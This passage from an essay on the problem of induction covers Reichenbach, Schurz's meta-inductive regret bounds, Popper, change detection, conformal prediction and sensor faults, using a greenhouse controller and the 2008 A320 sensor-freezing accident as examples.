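But it's also a different assumption. The hypothesis that the digits are 1 up to the 120th and 0 from then on gains probability relative to the coin hypothesis exactly as fast as "always 1" does, just as an expiring law gained as fast as a permanent one. If both hypotheses started with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, they are now equally probable, and the learner has excellent evidence that its world has been orderly but no basis for predicting the next digit.

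A defender can say that the two hypotheses shouldn't have started with equal weight. Writing the number 120 into a program takes about seven bits, so on a prior like Solomonoff's, order that stops at exactly that point starts with about 1/128 of the weight of order that never stops. The learner should then be more than 99 per cent confident of another 1. This prior is sensible, and most people reason roughly this way. But the factor of 128 came from the choice of programming language, before the learner saw any data, and the first 120 digits couldn't have changed it because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

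Alternatively, the learner could treat each digit as a chance for the pattern to break. The pattern has held for 119 digits, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/121 that it breaks at the next one. But to use the rule, the learner must already assume that the pattern's past record is a guide to its future.

So Yudkowsky's argument needs a second premise, that among the orderly hypotheses, those in which the order continues have a reasonable share of the prior. Both premises are modest, and it would be odd to call someone irrational for holding them. But a long record can reduce doubt only about the first premise, not about the second, which is the one Hume doubted.

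### Particular facts instead of one principle

The approaches so far are attempts to support every induction with a single assumption or prior. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Hume made a logical mistake in looking for such a thing. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but we don't all have the same mother.

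Norton calls his version of this view a material theory of induction, because it holds that the facts of a case justify an inference, rather than the inference's logical form. His best-known example compares two arguments. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. The arguments have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. A single careful measurement may be enough to support it, but even a hundred wouldn't be enough for wax. This is because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally agree in properties like melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

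This explains something that Laplace's rule can't, since the rule gives the same probability after the same number of successes whatever the subject. It also suggests that scientists deal with grue in practice by using what they know about emeralds, rather than by comparing the words "green" and "grue" in the abstract. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and chemists know of nothing that would change how those atoms absorb light on a particular date.

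Okasha denies that there are any general rules of induction, but he accepts updating by Bayes's theorem. He doesn't count this as a rule of induction because such a rule would tell someone what to believe given only her data, whereas the result of Bayesian updating also depends on her prior beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect his view with the no-free-lunch theorems. On their reading, both exclude rules that take only data as input but allow general procedures that also take a model, which incorporates the local facts.

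But people learned these facts by induction. Chemists found out that the elements are uniform in their properties by measuring samples, and that inference relied on further facts. Sober stresses that the assumptions still need support, which leads to the regress that Okasha thinks may be less bad than Hume's circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, and it is hard to disagree, because an endless chain of reasons still doesn't give a sceptic what he asked for. The practical gain is that someone can investigate whether this wax is a single substance, but not whether nature is uniform.

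Marc Lange has argued that scientists sometimes generalise successfully in fields where they have almost no background theory. But the greenhouse controller started with no background information at all, so it had no local facts to justify its first induction.

The builder of the greenhouse controller already knew that greenhouse air changes little in ten minutes and follows the sun, so she could give the controller a model with 144 daily time slots and a slow drift. After five days, the controller has five readings for each slot and can begin to predict. Without that model, there is no reason to group today's noon reading with yesterday's noon reading rather than yesterday's midnight reading, so no reading counts as a repeat of an earlier one.

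The 24-hour length of a day justifies this grouping. That length is a particular fact about one planet, not a law of nature, let alone a necessary one, since the Earth's rotation is very gradually slowing down. Yet it supports the controller's inference as well as any law could. The builder knows it from the length of past days.

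## Is there a reason to predict from the past that holds in any world?

Every learner has to assume something before it sees any data, and its later record can't fully justify the assumption. Some philosophers therefore try to show, without assuming anything about the world, that no other available method would do better than induction, instead of trying to show that induction will succeed. If they are right, an agent has a reason to predict from the past whether or not its world has laws, necessary or otherwise.

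### Reichenbach's wager

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the best-known early attempt to find a reason for induction that holds in any world, in 1938. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he accepts Hume's argument that nobody can prove an inductive conclusion true, but denies that justification requires such a proof. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that nothing else could. The operation is justified even though it may fail. Reichenbach wanted to show that induction is justified in the same way.

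Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding limits. Suppose the greenhouse controller records each day whether the afternoon got hotter than 30 °C and keeps calculating the share of hot afternoons so far. If that share settles towards some number as the record grows, the number is its limit. An exceptionless law is the special case where the limit is 1. Reichenbach's rule, which later writers call the straight rule, is to expect the long-run share to be about what it has been so far. No rule can find a limit that doesn't exist, but if there is one, the straight rule's estimate eventually gets as close to it as anyone likes and stays there, by the definition of a limit.

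This argument needs no necessary laws. Reichenbach thought that philosophers who looked for "necessary qualities of the world" to guarantee induction were bound to fail, because nobody can prove a substantive claim about nature that way. He regarded predictions as wagers. People usually believe they will win these wagers, and he thought this belief was useful but unjustified.

Infinitely many other rules find the same limit, which is a difficulty Reichenbach saw himself. For example, a rule could add 100/*n* to the share observed after *n* days. That adds 0.5 after 200 days but only 0.001 after 100,000, so the rule agrees with the straight rule in the long run. A rule with a suitable correction can predict anything for tomorrow and still be right in the long run. Reichenbach replied that his own rule carried the smallest risk and that the choice hardly mattered because all these rules agree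 in the end, but the choice does matter for plants that have to survive this summer.

A worse difficulty is that other methods can succeed where the frequency has no limit. Suppose one hot afternoon is followed by two cool ones, four hot ones, eight cool ones and so on, doubling each time. The share of hot afternoons swings between about one third and two thirds forever, so there is no limit for the straight rule to find, yet anyone who notices the pattern can predict every afternoon. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this kind of objection the most destructive one, and adds that a clairvoyant could also predict such a sequence perfectly. Reichenbach answered that we would need induction to check the clairvoyant's record. That is true, but it only shows that induction is a good way to judge forecasters. The straight rule's own forecasts could still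 be much worse than the clairvoyant's.

### Weights that follow the record

Schurz (2024) develops Reichenbach's answer into a theory in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*. He distinguishes object-induction, which is predicting events from past events, from meta-induction, which is relying on prediction methods according to their past success. He concedes that nobody can prove in advance that object-induction is the best method, since a clairvoyant might beat it. But he thinks mathematicians working on machine learning have proved something very close to such a guarantee for meta-induction.

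The proof concerns a repeated game. In each round, every method in a fixed set makes a forecast, and the agent combines these into a forecast of its own. Then the outcome arrives, and each forecast receives a loss between 0, for a perfect forecast, and 1, for the worst possible. The agent has to see the forecasts but doesn't have to understand the methods, so the set can include a horoscope. Each method gets a weight:

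weight = exp(−η × the method's total loss so far)

The agent's forecast is the weighted average of all the methods' forecasts. The learning rate η determines how quickly the weights respond to losses. With *N* methods, Schurz sets η to √(8 ln *N* ÷ (*n* + 1)) after *n* rounds.

Suppose three methods forecast the probability of a hot afternoon. "Same again" gives 0.9 after a hot day and 0.1 after a cool one, "opposite" does the reverse, and "undecided" always gives 0.5. The loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a hot afternoon and 0 for a cool one. On eight of the first ten days, the weather was the same as the day before. The learning rate is now 0.89, and today was hot.

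| Method | Total loss | Share of the weight | Forecast for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same again | 2.6 | 88% | 0.9 |
| Undecided | 5.0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 7.4 | 1% | 0.1 |

The combined forecast is 0.85. If the weather began to alternate, the weight would move to "opposite" without anyone changing the rule.

### The regret bound

Regret is how much more loss the agent suffers than the best single method in the set. The proof that regret stays small is easiest if the agent knows the number of rounds, *T*, in advance and keeps η fixed.

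Every method starts with a weight of 1, so the total weight is *N*. At the end, the total is at least the weight of the best method, which limits how far it can have shrunk. But the total has to shrink whenever the agent does badly, because the agent's forecast is bad only if methods with a lot of weight made bad forecasts. More exactly, each round multiplies the total by at most exp(−η × the agent's loss + η²/8). Putting the two limits together gives:

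regret ≤ (ln *N*) ÷ η + η*T* ÷ 8

The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which method is best, and a high learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of reacting to luck, and a high learning rate increases it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

regret ≤ √((*T* ÷ 2) × ln *N*)

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 53.7, so the agent's total loss exceeds the best method's by at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. An agent that doesn't know *T* can use Schurz's falling learning rate, which raises this bound to about 215, or 0.022 per round.

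The proof doesn't use probabilities or laws. The bound holds whether the outcomes follow a strict law, come from coin tosses, or come from an opponent who can see the weights and picks each outcome to do as much damage as possible.

The guarantee has three conditions: losses must stay between 0 and 1, the loss of an averaged forecast must never exceed the average of the separate losses, and the agent must be allowed to average. Suppose instead that the agent must answer "hot" or "cool", and its two methods are "always hot" and "always cool". Whatever it answers, an opponent can make the afternoon turn out the other way, so it can be wrong 10,000 times out of 10,000, even though one of the two methods must have been right at least 5,000 times. Copying whichever method has the best record so far also lacks this guarantee, for similar reasons.

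The guarantee is much stronger for some ways of scoring forecasts, such as the commonly used negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that with this score and a learning rate of 1, the weighting rule is the same as Bayesian updating from equal priors. The regret is then at most ln *N*, or about 2.3 for ten methods, even after a million rounds.

In his later work on Solomonoff's learner, Sterkenburg applies the same reasoning to a set that contains every computable predictor. The resulting guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes and restricts only the rivals with which it compares the learner, whereas the theorem about the learner's squared errors requires the world to be computable. The guarantee lets the learner do worse than its rivals, by an amount that differs from one rival to another. In a related theorem in *Understanding Generalization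 Requires Universal Induction*, this amount depends on how much information the rival contains about the sequence, so a rival that stores the whole sequence can outperform the learner by an enormous margin without violating the guarantee.

### Low regret without success

The guarantee is only that the agent will predict nearly as well as the best method in its set. If fair coin tosses decide the weather, no method in the set will predict it well, and neither will the agent. Schurz accepts this, and says that even in such a world a method can be the best available.

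This also answers an objection based on the no-free-lunch theorems. If every sequence of hot and cool afternoons gets equal weight, every way of forecasting, including the weighting rule, has an average loss of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. That is compatible with the regret bound. If the weather alternates every day, "same again" finishes about 8,000 behind "opposite", while the weighting rule never finishes more than about 107 behind the best of the ten methods. This protection against falling far behind comes with slightly worse results in many other histories. An agent that doesn't know which history it is in has a good reason to want the protection, even if it doesn't expect to forecast better on average.

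### The step to ordinary induction

So far the argument supports only the weighting rule. Schurz then adds that methods based on object-induction have done better than clairvoyance, guesswork and other alternatives. Meta-induction therefore favours them, and we are justified in continuing to use them. He thinks this argument from past success isn't circular, because a mathematical proof now justifies following past success.

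J. B. Pitts objects that scientists reject clairvoyance because it conflicts with science, and science already depends on object-induction. Schurz replies that the clairvoyants' poor record is reason enough to reject them. He also accepts that the proof can't explain why object-induction has done so well. He thinks the minimal explanation is that the parts of the world where people used it contained regularities, whether strict or only statistical, and this explanation doesn't require the regularities to be necessary.

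Sterkenburg thinks the argument may be as close as anyone can get to justifying induction, but he finds gaps in the second step. One is that an agent can favour a method without following its forecasts. Suppose object-induction has 40 per cent of the weight and forecasts 0.9, while twelve rivals with 5 per cent each forecast 0.1. The combined forecast is 0.42, so the agent expects a cool afternoon even though its favourite method forecasts a hot one. Schurz therefore needs the premise that object-induction has beaten its rivals by so much that it has nearly all the weight.

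The other gap is that this would justify following object-induction only for now. If a rival starts to do better next month, the weighting rule will shift its weight to the rival, so its guarantee can't justify a policy of following object-induction whatever happens. In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) argues that the justification doesn't pass from the level of methods to the level of events at all. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (2025) also objects to the second step and grants the first for the sake of argument.

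Schurz gives two replies to Sterkenburg. The first, which seems fair, is that a justification that later evidence could overturn is no worse than the support scientists have for their theories. The second extends the game to forecasts about the distant future. Some methods give a sequence of events the same probability whatever order the events come in, a property called exchangeability. Such a method treats tomorrow and a day ten years away alike, so he thinks its record can support its forecasts for both. A sceptic can still point out that the record contains only forecasts whose dates have passed.

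Even with this extension, Schurz doesn't claim to justify generalisations meant to hold forever, which he says require principles that go beyond success in prediction. Meta-induction therefore can't justify permanent laws, but the controller doesn't need them. The builder could also avoid the problem by installing the weighting rule itself instead of whichever method is currently ahead.

### Which methods are in the set?

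An agent can have low regret and still do very badly if its set contains only bad methods. The composition of the set also affects what the agent predicts tomorrow. A method that agrees with "same again" until tonight and predicts the opposite from tomorrow has the same record as "same again", so it gets the same weight. If the builder adds a thousand such methods, differing only in what they predict next year, the agent will expect the opposite of "same again" tomorrow. The regret bound for 1,001 methods is about 186, so the guarantee is hardly any worse, and the agent would soon recover if it were wrong. But the thousand methods have the same record as "same again", so the agent favors their prediction only because there are more of them, and their number acts as a prior.

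Schurz sets Goodman's "grue" problem aside by requiring descriptions in purely qualitative terms. Sterkenburg considers this a weak response. He suggests comparing science as a whole with the alternatives people actually propose, such as horoscopes, since the argument needs only science's record, not a definition of its method. This works if everyone agrees on the list of alternatives.

But people keep proposing new methods. In a sequel, *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2022) argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that holds for a growing set of methods. Schurz says that he has extended his results to such sets. An infinite set is harder, because an agent can't give infinitely many methods equal starting weights that add up to 1. If the weights are unequal, ln *N* in the guarantee becomes ln(1/*w*), where *w* is a method's starting weight, so the guarantee is weaker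 for methods that start with less weight. The agent then needs a prior after all. A bad prior slows the agent down, but it eventually catches up with any good method whose starting weight is above zero.

### The outcomes come from the sensors

In all these results, the agent learns after each round how the forecasts turned out. The greenhouse controller learns this from its probes.

Suppose a hidden heater adds five degrees to every reading. One method forecasts the true air temperature perfectly, and another forecasts the readings perfectly. The controller divides each error by 20 degrees to keep losses between 0 and 1, so the first method loses 0.25 in every round. With η set for 10,000 rounds, that method has only about 0.3 per cent of the weight after 1,000 readings, or roughly a week. The controller's regret is still small, as the theorem guarantees in any world, but the guarantee covers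 only forecasts of what the controller will record.

Could the controller use the same rule to choose between sensors? It would treat each probe's reading as a forecast of the air temperature, and it would then need the air temperature to calculate the losses. It has three substitutes, and none of them works:

- It could use the middle of the three readings. But if the heater warms two of the probes, the middle reading is too high, and the accurate probe gets the loss.
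- It could use one probe as the standard. That probe would always score perfectly, just as Roxanne's petrol gauge did when she checked it against itself.
- It could use each probe's own next reading. This would favour the most predictable probe, and a heater on a timer can make a probe more predictable.

The rule does work if the controller sometimes gets an outcome that it has other grounds to trust, such as a reading from the installer's reference thermometer. These checks can be rare. *Non-stationary Bandits and Meta-Learning with a Small Set of Optimal Arms* (2022) analyses a game in which the player incurs a penalty for information about losses. The bound on regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds instead of the square root, but the regret per round still shrinks towards zero. So a few good checks can support a great deal of trust in a probe, though the controller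 needs some other reason to trust the reference thermometer.

The vents add a complication because the controller's forecasts affect the outcomes. If it forecasts a hot afternoon, it opens the vents and the afternoon may stay cool. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. It defines regret by scoring every rival on the outcomes that the agent's own forecasts brought about, not on those the rival's forecasts would have produced. An agent can therefore have low regret just by being accurate, even if a different forecast would have led to an afternoon that was easier to predict. Low regret also doesn't mean that the vents were open at the right times for the plants.

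### Deploying the best available model

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, apply Schurz's argument to the decision to deploy a machine-learning model. Developers who deploy a model because it did well on held-out data are making their own induction, that the conditions of use will resemble the test data. Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can show this induction to be reliable without circular reasoning. They think developers can justify their choice only on the grounds that the model is the best available, given how all the available models have performed so far. They therefore recommend public leaderboards that record how models perform, including after deployment.

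This describes the developers' position honestly, and shared records would certainly help. But the guarantee supports the argument less than it appears to, because the regret bound covers the weighted average of all the models, while a company that deploys the model at the top of a leaderboard uses only the current leader. The difference is small if one model stays well ahead, but if the lead keeps changing, the company can do much worse than the best model.

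The best available model also may not be good enough to use. Reichenbach compared induction to fishing in unexplored water, where a fisherman might as well cast his net. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marc Lange's objection that this assumes the fisherman loses nothing by trying. Opening the vents on a cold day harms the plants, so the builder also has to compare following the best model with leaving the vents shut.

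Spelda and Stritecky recognise that records help less where nobody can check the outcome. For example, astronomers combine radio telescopes to make images of very distant objects, and a model fills in the missing parts using what it learned from ordinary or simulated images. Nobody can compare the result with the object, so they conclude that the model can be optimal only relative to what people can observe now. Where outcomes arrive late, they expect higher regret in the meantime.

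### Testing without justification

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Hume and thought scientists could do without induction. On his account, a scientist proposes a bold hypothesis, deduces a prediction from it and tests the prediction. If the prediction fails, logic alone shows that the hypothesis is false. If it succeeds, the hypothesis survives for now, and scientists need not claim that passing the test makes it probable.

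Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, uses Popper's view to criticize machine learning. Training fits a neural network to examples, so the network may fail on a case unlike any of them. A good explanation can cover cases nobody has observed. For example, astronomers can predict that the Sun will die, though nobody has seen that happen. Habaraduwa adopts the physicist David Deutsch's test that a good explanation should be hard to vary. The Greek myth that explains the seasons through the goddess Demeter's daughter fails this test because any other god would explain them equally well.

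Habaraduwa contrasts prediction with explanation too sharply. He presents Carl Friedrich Gauss's prediction of where the lost asteroid Ceres would reappear, made by fitting six numbers to 22 observations, as prediction without explanation. But Gauss took the form of his equation from Kepler's laws, so his prediction also relied on explanation. The paper also cites failures of learned systems in medical imaging (2020) and in a slightly altered game (2017), but these don't establish what later systems can do. Still, a model can predict its training data well for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

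Popper's view works less well as a guide to action. The installer's forty comparisons refuted neither "this probe is accurate" nor the grue-like hypothesis that it will read three degrees high after the end of July. According to the encyclopedia, strictly deductive reasoning gives no reason to prefer one unrefuted hypothesis over another, and Wesley Salmon objected that practical decisions need such a reason. Popper did say that some hypotheses are better corroborated than others, meaning roughly that they have survived more severe tests, but these two have survived the same tests.

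Deutsch's criterion does better here. The end of July could be any other date without affecting how well the hypothesis explains the record, so that hypothesis is easy to vary and the simpler one isn't. This is a sensible reason to prefer the simpler one, but if the installer connects the vents in August because of it, he is betting that hard-to-vary hypotheses will keep predicting correctly. Reichenbach similarly pointed out that a philosopher who rejects induction still turns the steering wheel right to go right, though deductive logic doesn't rule out that the car will go left this time.

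Popper's method also depends on the agent's inputs. When a reading of 15 °C contradicts a forecast of 30 °C, logic shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The controller can count the forecast as refuted only if it trusts the probe.

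## What happens when the world stops matching the past?

In "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) reproduced by Standard Ebooks, Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner fed it every day of its life and then wrung its neck. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to it. If the chicken had used Laplace's rule, 42 days of feeding would have given it a probability of 43/44, or about 98 per cent, for being fed again. That probability would have risen with each feeding and been highest on the morning the chicken died.

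The chicken's trust could have been justified even though it turned out to be mistaken, because on Russell's view a probability is always relative to some data. A man who has seen a great many white swans and no others may soundly argue that all swans are probably white, even though there are black swans he has never seen. If he also knew that colour varies a lot within many species, he should have been less confident, but that knowledge would add to his data rather than correct a mistake in his argument.

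The same method would have given the chicken a better prediction with different data. If it had a record of twenty earlier flocks, each fed daily for about six weeks and then killed, Laplace's rule, applied to flocks instead of days, would give a probability of 21/22, about 95 per cent, that the next flock would end the same way.

Necessary laws would not have saved the chicken, because the farmer broke no law of nature when he stopped feeding it. Russell points out that a large body could strike the Earth and stop the sunrise without any exception to the laws of motion. He gives two answers to anyone who appeals to the "reign of law". First, even if some exceptionless law covers our case, we can't be sure we have found that law rather than a rule with exceptions. Second, our belief that laws will go on holding itself depends on induction. The first answer matters most in the greenhouse,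 because nearly every pattern in the log depends on the weather, the equipment and what people do.

### Four changes in the greenhouse

The controller learned its model between February and July. The table lists four things that might happen later and the change in degrees each would cause.

| What changes | Example | True air temperature | Second probe | Other two probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The air | A gardener lights a stove | +10 | +10 | +10 |
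| One probe | Damp gets into the second probe's wiring | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| The air and one probe | A storm breaks a pane, and rain gets into the second probe | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Conditions that affect all the probes | Low autumn sun shines straight onto the beam | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The stove and the autumn sun produce the same readings, although the plants are hot in only one case. The storm is worse for a controller that has only the second probe. The air has cooled by five degrees and the probe now reads five degrees too high, so the reading exactly matches the controller's prediction even though two parts of its model have become false.

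All four are distribution shifts, where the conditions of use differ from the conditions the model learned from. Spelda and Stritecky describe two assumptions developers make about such shifts. The stricter one is that there is a single, unchanging distribution. The looser one allows several distributions, provided that something about them stays fixed and the shifts stay within limits. A builder who trained the controller for three full years could hope to satisfy the looser assumption for the autumn sun, which returns every year, but not for the first stove anyone brings in. Both assumptions are especially doubtful in a hostile setting, because an adversary can choose data to make the shift as large as possible.

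### Thirty degrees instead of twenty

Suppose the controller expects 20 °C and the second probe reads 30 °C. As with the filter's test, the reading alone doesn't show whether the air has warmed to 30 °C or the probe reads ten degrees too high. The air could also be at 25 °C, with the probe reading five degrees too high.

Suppose the gardener lights the stove in 2 out of every 1,000 ten-minute intervals, and the probe develops a ten-degree fault in 1 out of 1,000. Either event would produce a reading of about 30. The odds favor the stove by 2 to 1 both before and after the reading.

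A second, independent probe changes this a great deal. If it reads 20, the likely explanations are that the first probe failed, with a probability of 0.001, or that the air warmed and the second probe failed in the opposite direction, with a probability of at most 0.002 × 0.001. The odds are at least 500 to 1 that the first probe is at fault. If the second probe also reads 30, the odds are at least 2,000 to 1 that the cause is the stove rather than two separate faults. But if direct sunlight heats both probes in 1 interval out of 2,000, the odds are only 4 to 1 that the cause is the stove rather than the sun. A third probe on the same beam won't improve those odds, because agreement between probes can't rule out an error they all share.

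If the controller knows how stoves and faults behave, it can also use changes in the reading over time to tell them apart. Air cools gradually after a fire goes out, while a reading thrown off by a loose wire may return to the correct value at once. The controller can also test the probe by opening the vents. Suppose it is 12 °C outside, and opening the vents for ten minutes brings the air halfway to the outdoor temperature. If the air is really at 30, it will fall to 21 and the probe will read 21. If the air is at 20 and the probe reads ten degrees high, the air will fall to 16 and the probe will read 26. The test cools the plants a little, and it relies on the air cooling at the same rate as it did last month.

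Self-driving cars can keep several explanations open in a similar way. In a 2022 presentation, Jha and colleagues suggest that a car unsure whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian should track both possibilities. Bicycles tend to move with the traffic and pedestrians across it, so one model will soon have smaller prediction errors. In fog that hides the lane markings, a car could use radar to find nearby cars and work out the lanes from their positions.

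They also suggest preparing for events before any sensor detects them. If a truck blocks the view, the car can add a possible vehicle behind it to its model, with a low probability. If a vehicle then appears, the car only has to revise that probability. For the same reason, the greenhouse's builder could include "someone has lit a stove" among the controller's hypotheses. This helps only with events someone has thought of. Their method for telling sensor faults from changes in the world also assumes that errors in interpreting the sensors are independent, rare and confined to a few sensors, which is not true of the errors caused by the autumn sun.

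### Adding up small surprises

Many changes are too small to notice in any one reading. If a probe starts to read one standard deviation too high, a test that rejects only errors larger than three standard deviations will accept nearly all of its readings.

The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. Let *z* be the latest prediction error, in standard deviations. The test keeps a running sum *S*:

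new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *z* − *k*)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* lowers the sum at each step, so ordinary errors cancel out while a persistent shift builds up. Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to catch. The next table shows a run with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, in which the probe starts to read high at the third reading.

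| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error *z* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Sum *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The alarm goes off at the ninth reading, although no single error reached two standard deviations. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect a probe that reads low.

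If the errors follow the bell curve, *z* − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a shift of one standard deviation and no change. *S* is therefore the total evidence for a shift, counted from whichever starting point makes that evidence strongest. When *S* reaches a threshold of 5, the readings since that point are about 148 times as probable if the errors have shifted as if they haven't.

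Because the starting point isn't fixed in advance, the test will sometimes mistake bad luck for a shift. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. A standard approximation gives these averages for a shift of one standard deviation.

| Threshold *h* | Time between false alarms | Delay before a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 340 readings (2.3 days) | 8 readings (1 hour 20 minutes) |
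| 5 | About 940 readings (6.5 days) | 10 readings (1 hour 40 minutes) |
| 8 | About 19,000 readings (over 4 months) | 16 readings (2 hours 40 minutes) |

Raising the threshold by one delays detection by about two more readings and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, which is worthwhile unless an extra twenty minutes matters. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case, provided that the errors are independent and the engineer knows their distribution before and after the change. Greenhouse errors aren't independent, because a warm front makes many forecasts in a row too low, so the real controller would have more false alarms than the table shows.

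The forecasts also have to come from a model that doesn't adapt too quickly. If a probe starts reading two degrees high and stays there, the prediction errors of the filter with a gain of 0.8 are 2 degrees, then 0.4, then 0.08, so their sum stays small. A controller can avoid this by comparing its readings with forecasts from a fixed copy of its July model. That comparison will also raise an alarm when winter comes, and the controller will need other evidence that the cold is real.

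### Forecasts that widen after a miss

An agent that can't tell what has changed can still report that its forecasts have become less reliable. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single forecast with a range. If 90 per cent of the controller's past errors were smaller than half a degree, a forecast of 22 degrees becomes a range of 21.5 to 22.5. The range contains the next reading about 90 per cent of the time as long as past and future readings are exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift.

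Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. The controller keeps an adjustable number, α, and uses a range wide enough to have contained all but a share α of its past errors. If its target is to miss 10 per cent of the time, it changes α after every reading:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the reading fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With γ at 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next range. Each hit raises α by 0.001, which narrows the next range, so nine hits offset one miss.

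This rule has a guarantee that, like the regret bound for weighted forecasts, holds for any sequence of readings, even one that an opponent chooses. If α starts at 0.1, then after *T* readings:

distance between the actual miss rate and 0.1 ≤ (0.9 + γ) ÷ (γ*T*)

With γ at 0.01, the right-hand side is 91/*T*. After 1,000 readings, or about a week, the miss rate is between 0.9 and 19.1 per cent. After 10,000 readings, or about ten weeks, it is between 9.1 and 10.9 per cent.

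The proof first shows that α stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α falls to zero or below, the range includes every possible temperature, so the controller can't miss and α has to rise. When α reaches 1, the range is empty, so the controller must miss and α has to fall. The total change in α is γ times the difference between the target and actual number of misses, so that difference is bounded too.

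The proof also shows how the controller can meet its guaranteed miss rate without being useful. Suppose the greenhouse gets a powerful new stove in August, and every reading now differs from the forecast by more than any reading did in the spring. The controller still bases the widths of its ranges on the spring's errors. It misses twelve times in a row, which lowers α from 0.1 to −0.008. The range then includes every temperature for nine readings, while α climbs back to 0.001. At the tenth, the controller returns to a range based on the spring's errors and misses, which lowers α to −0.008 again. This cycle of nine ranges that include every temperature and one that misses repeats forever, so the long-run miss rate is exactly 10 per cent.

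A controller that learned from the new errors would escape the cycle, and practical versions do use recent errors. In later work, Gibbs and Candès run several values of γ side by side and weight each by its record, much as the weighting rule does with forecasters. But the guarantee concerns only the share of misses, and a range from 5 to 45 °C doesn't help the controller decide whether to open the vents. The builder should also watch the widths, because a range that keeps growing is a sign that the model no longer fits. Like the regret bound, the guarantee covers only the probes' readings.

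### Why no detector catches every change

Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method of detecting unfamiliar inputs is guaranteed to do better than chance unless its designers assume something about which unfamiliar inputs might arrive.

For example, suppose a detector examines each reading separately and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. It accepts 22.5 °C, a common reading. If the probe sticks at 22.5, the distribution of readings changes completely, but the detector flags none of them. Flagging 5 per cent of readings at random would catch more of the faulty ones.

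A detector that examines a whole day at a time would catch the stuck probe. But if it accepts even one day's record, a fault could reproduce that record, for example by sending last Tuesday's readings again. This holds for records of any length. The result assumes that the detector must accept some inputs and that any kind of change is possible. Engineers avoid it by dropping the second assumption. They can build a very good detector for stuck probes, another for slow drift and another for copied records, if they have reason to expect those faults.

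Developers often try to detect unfamiliar inputs with a neural network they trained for something else. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that the common methods for doing this measure the wrong thing. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them because the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two. Low confidence may just mean that an ordinary picture is hard to classify. The researchers think there is no simple fix, since nothing in the training required the network to represent what makes aeroplanes different from animals.

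### Two frozen sensors over the Mediterranean

Sensors on real aircraft have shared the same fault. An Airbus has three small vanes on its fuselage that measure the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In normal operation, the flight computers use the vanes' readings to stop the pilot from exceeding a safe angle.

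On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on a flight to check its systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner. According to *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, two of its sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight. The crew lost control while testing its stall protection, and all seven people on board died.

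Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that water had entered the sensor bodies and frozen on the bearings. Heaters warm the vanes on the outside but not the interiors of the sensor bodies.

According to the extracts of the final report that Albright reproduces, the sensors froze at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal angles for cruising. No system warned the crew of the blockage. The two sensors agreed closely, and each was reporting an angle it had often reported when it worked.

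The crew began the test at about 4,000 feet, letting the aircraft slow down and waiting for the computers to intervene. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack must increase, but the two frozen sensors kept reporting the cruising angle. The computers also used the frozen angles to calculate the speeds at which the protections should act, which are shown on the cockpit display. These limits therefore fell in proportion to the aircraft's own speed. A limit at 70 per cent of the current speed, for example, would be 119 knots when the aircraft was flying at 170 and 70 knots when it was flying at 100, so the aircraft could never slow down enough to reach it. At 99 knots, the third sensor, which still worked, triggered the stall warning.

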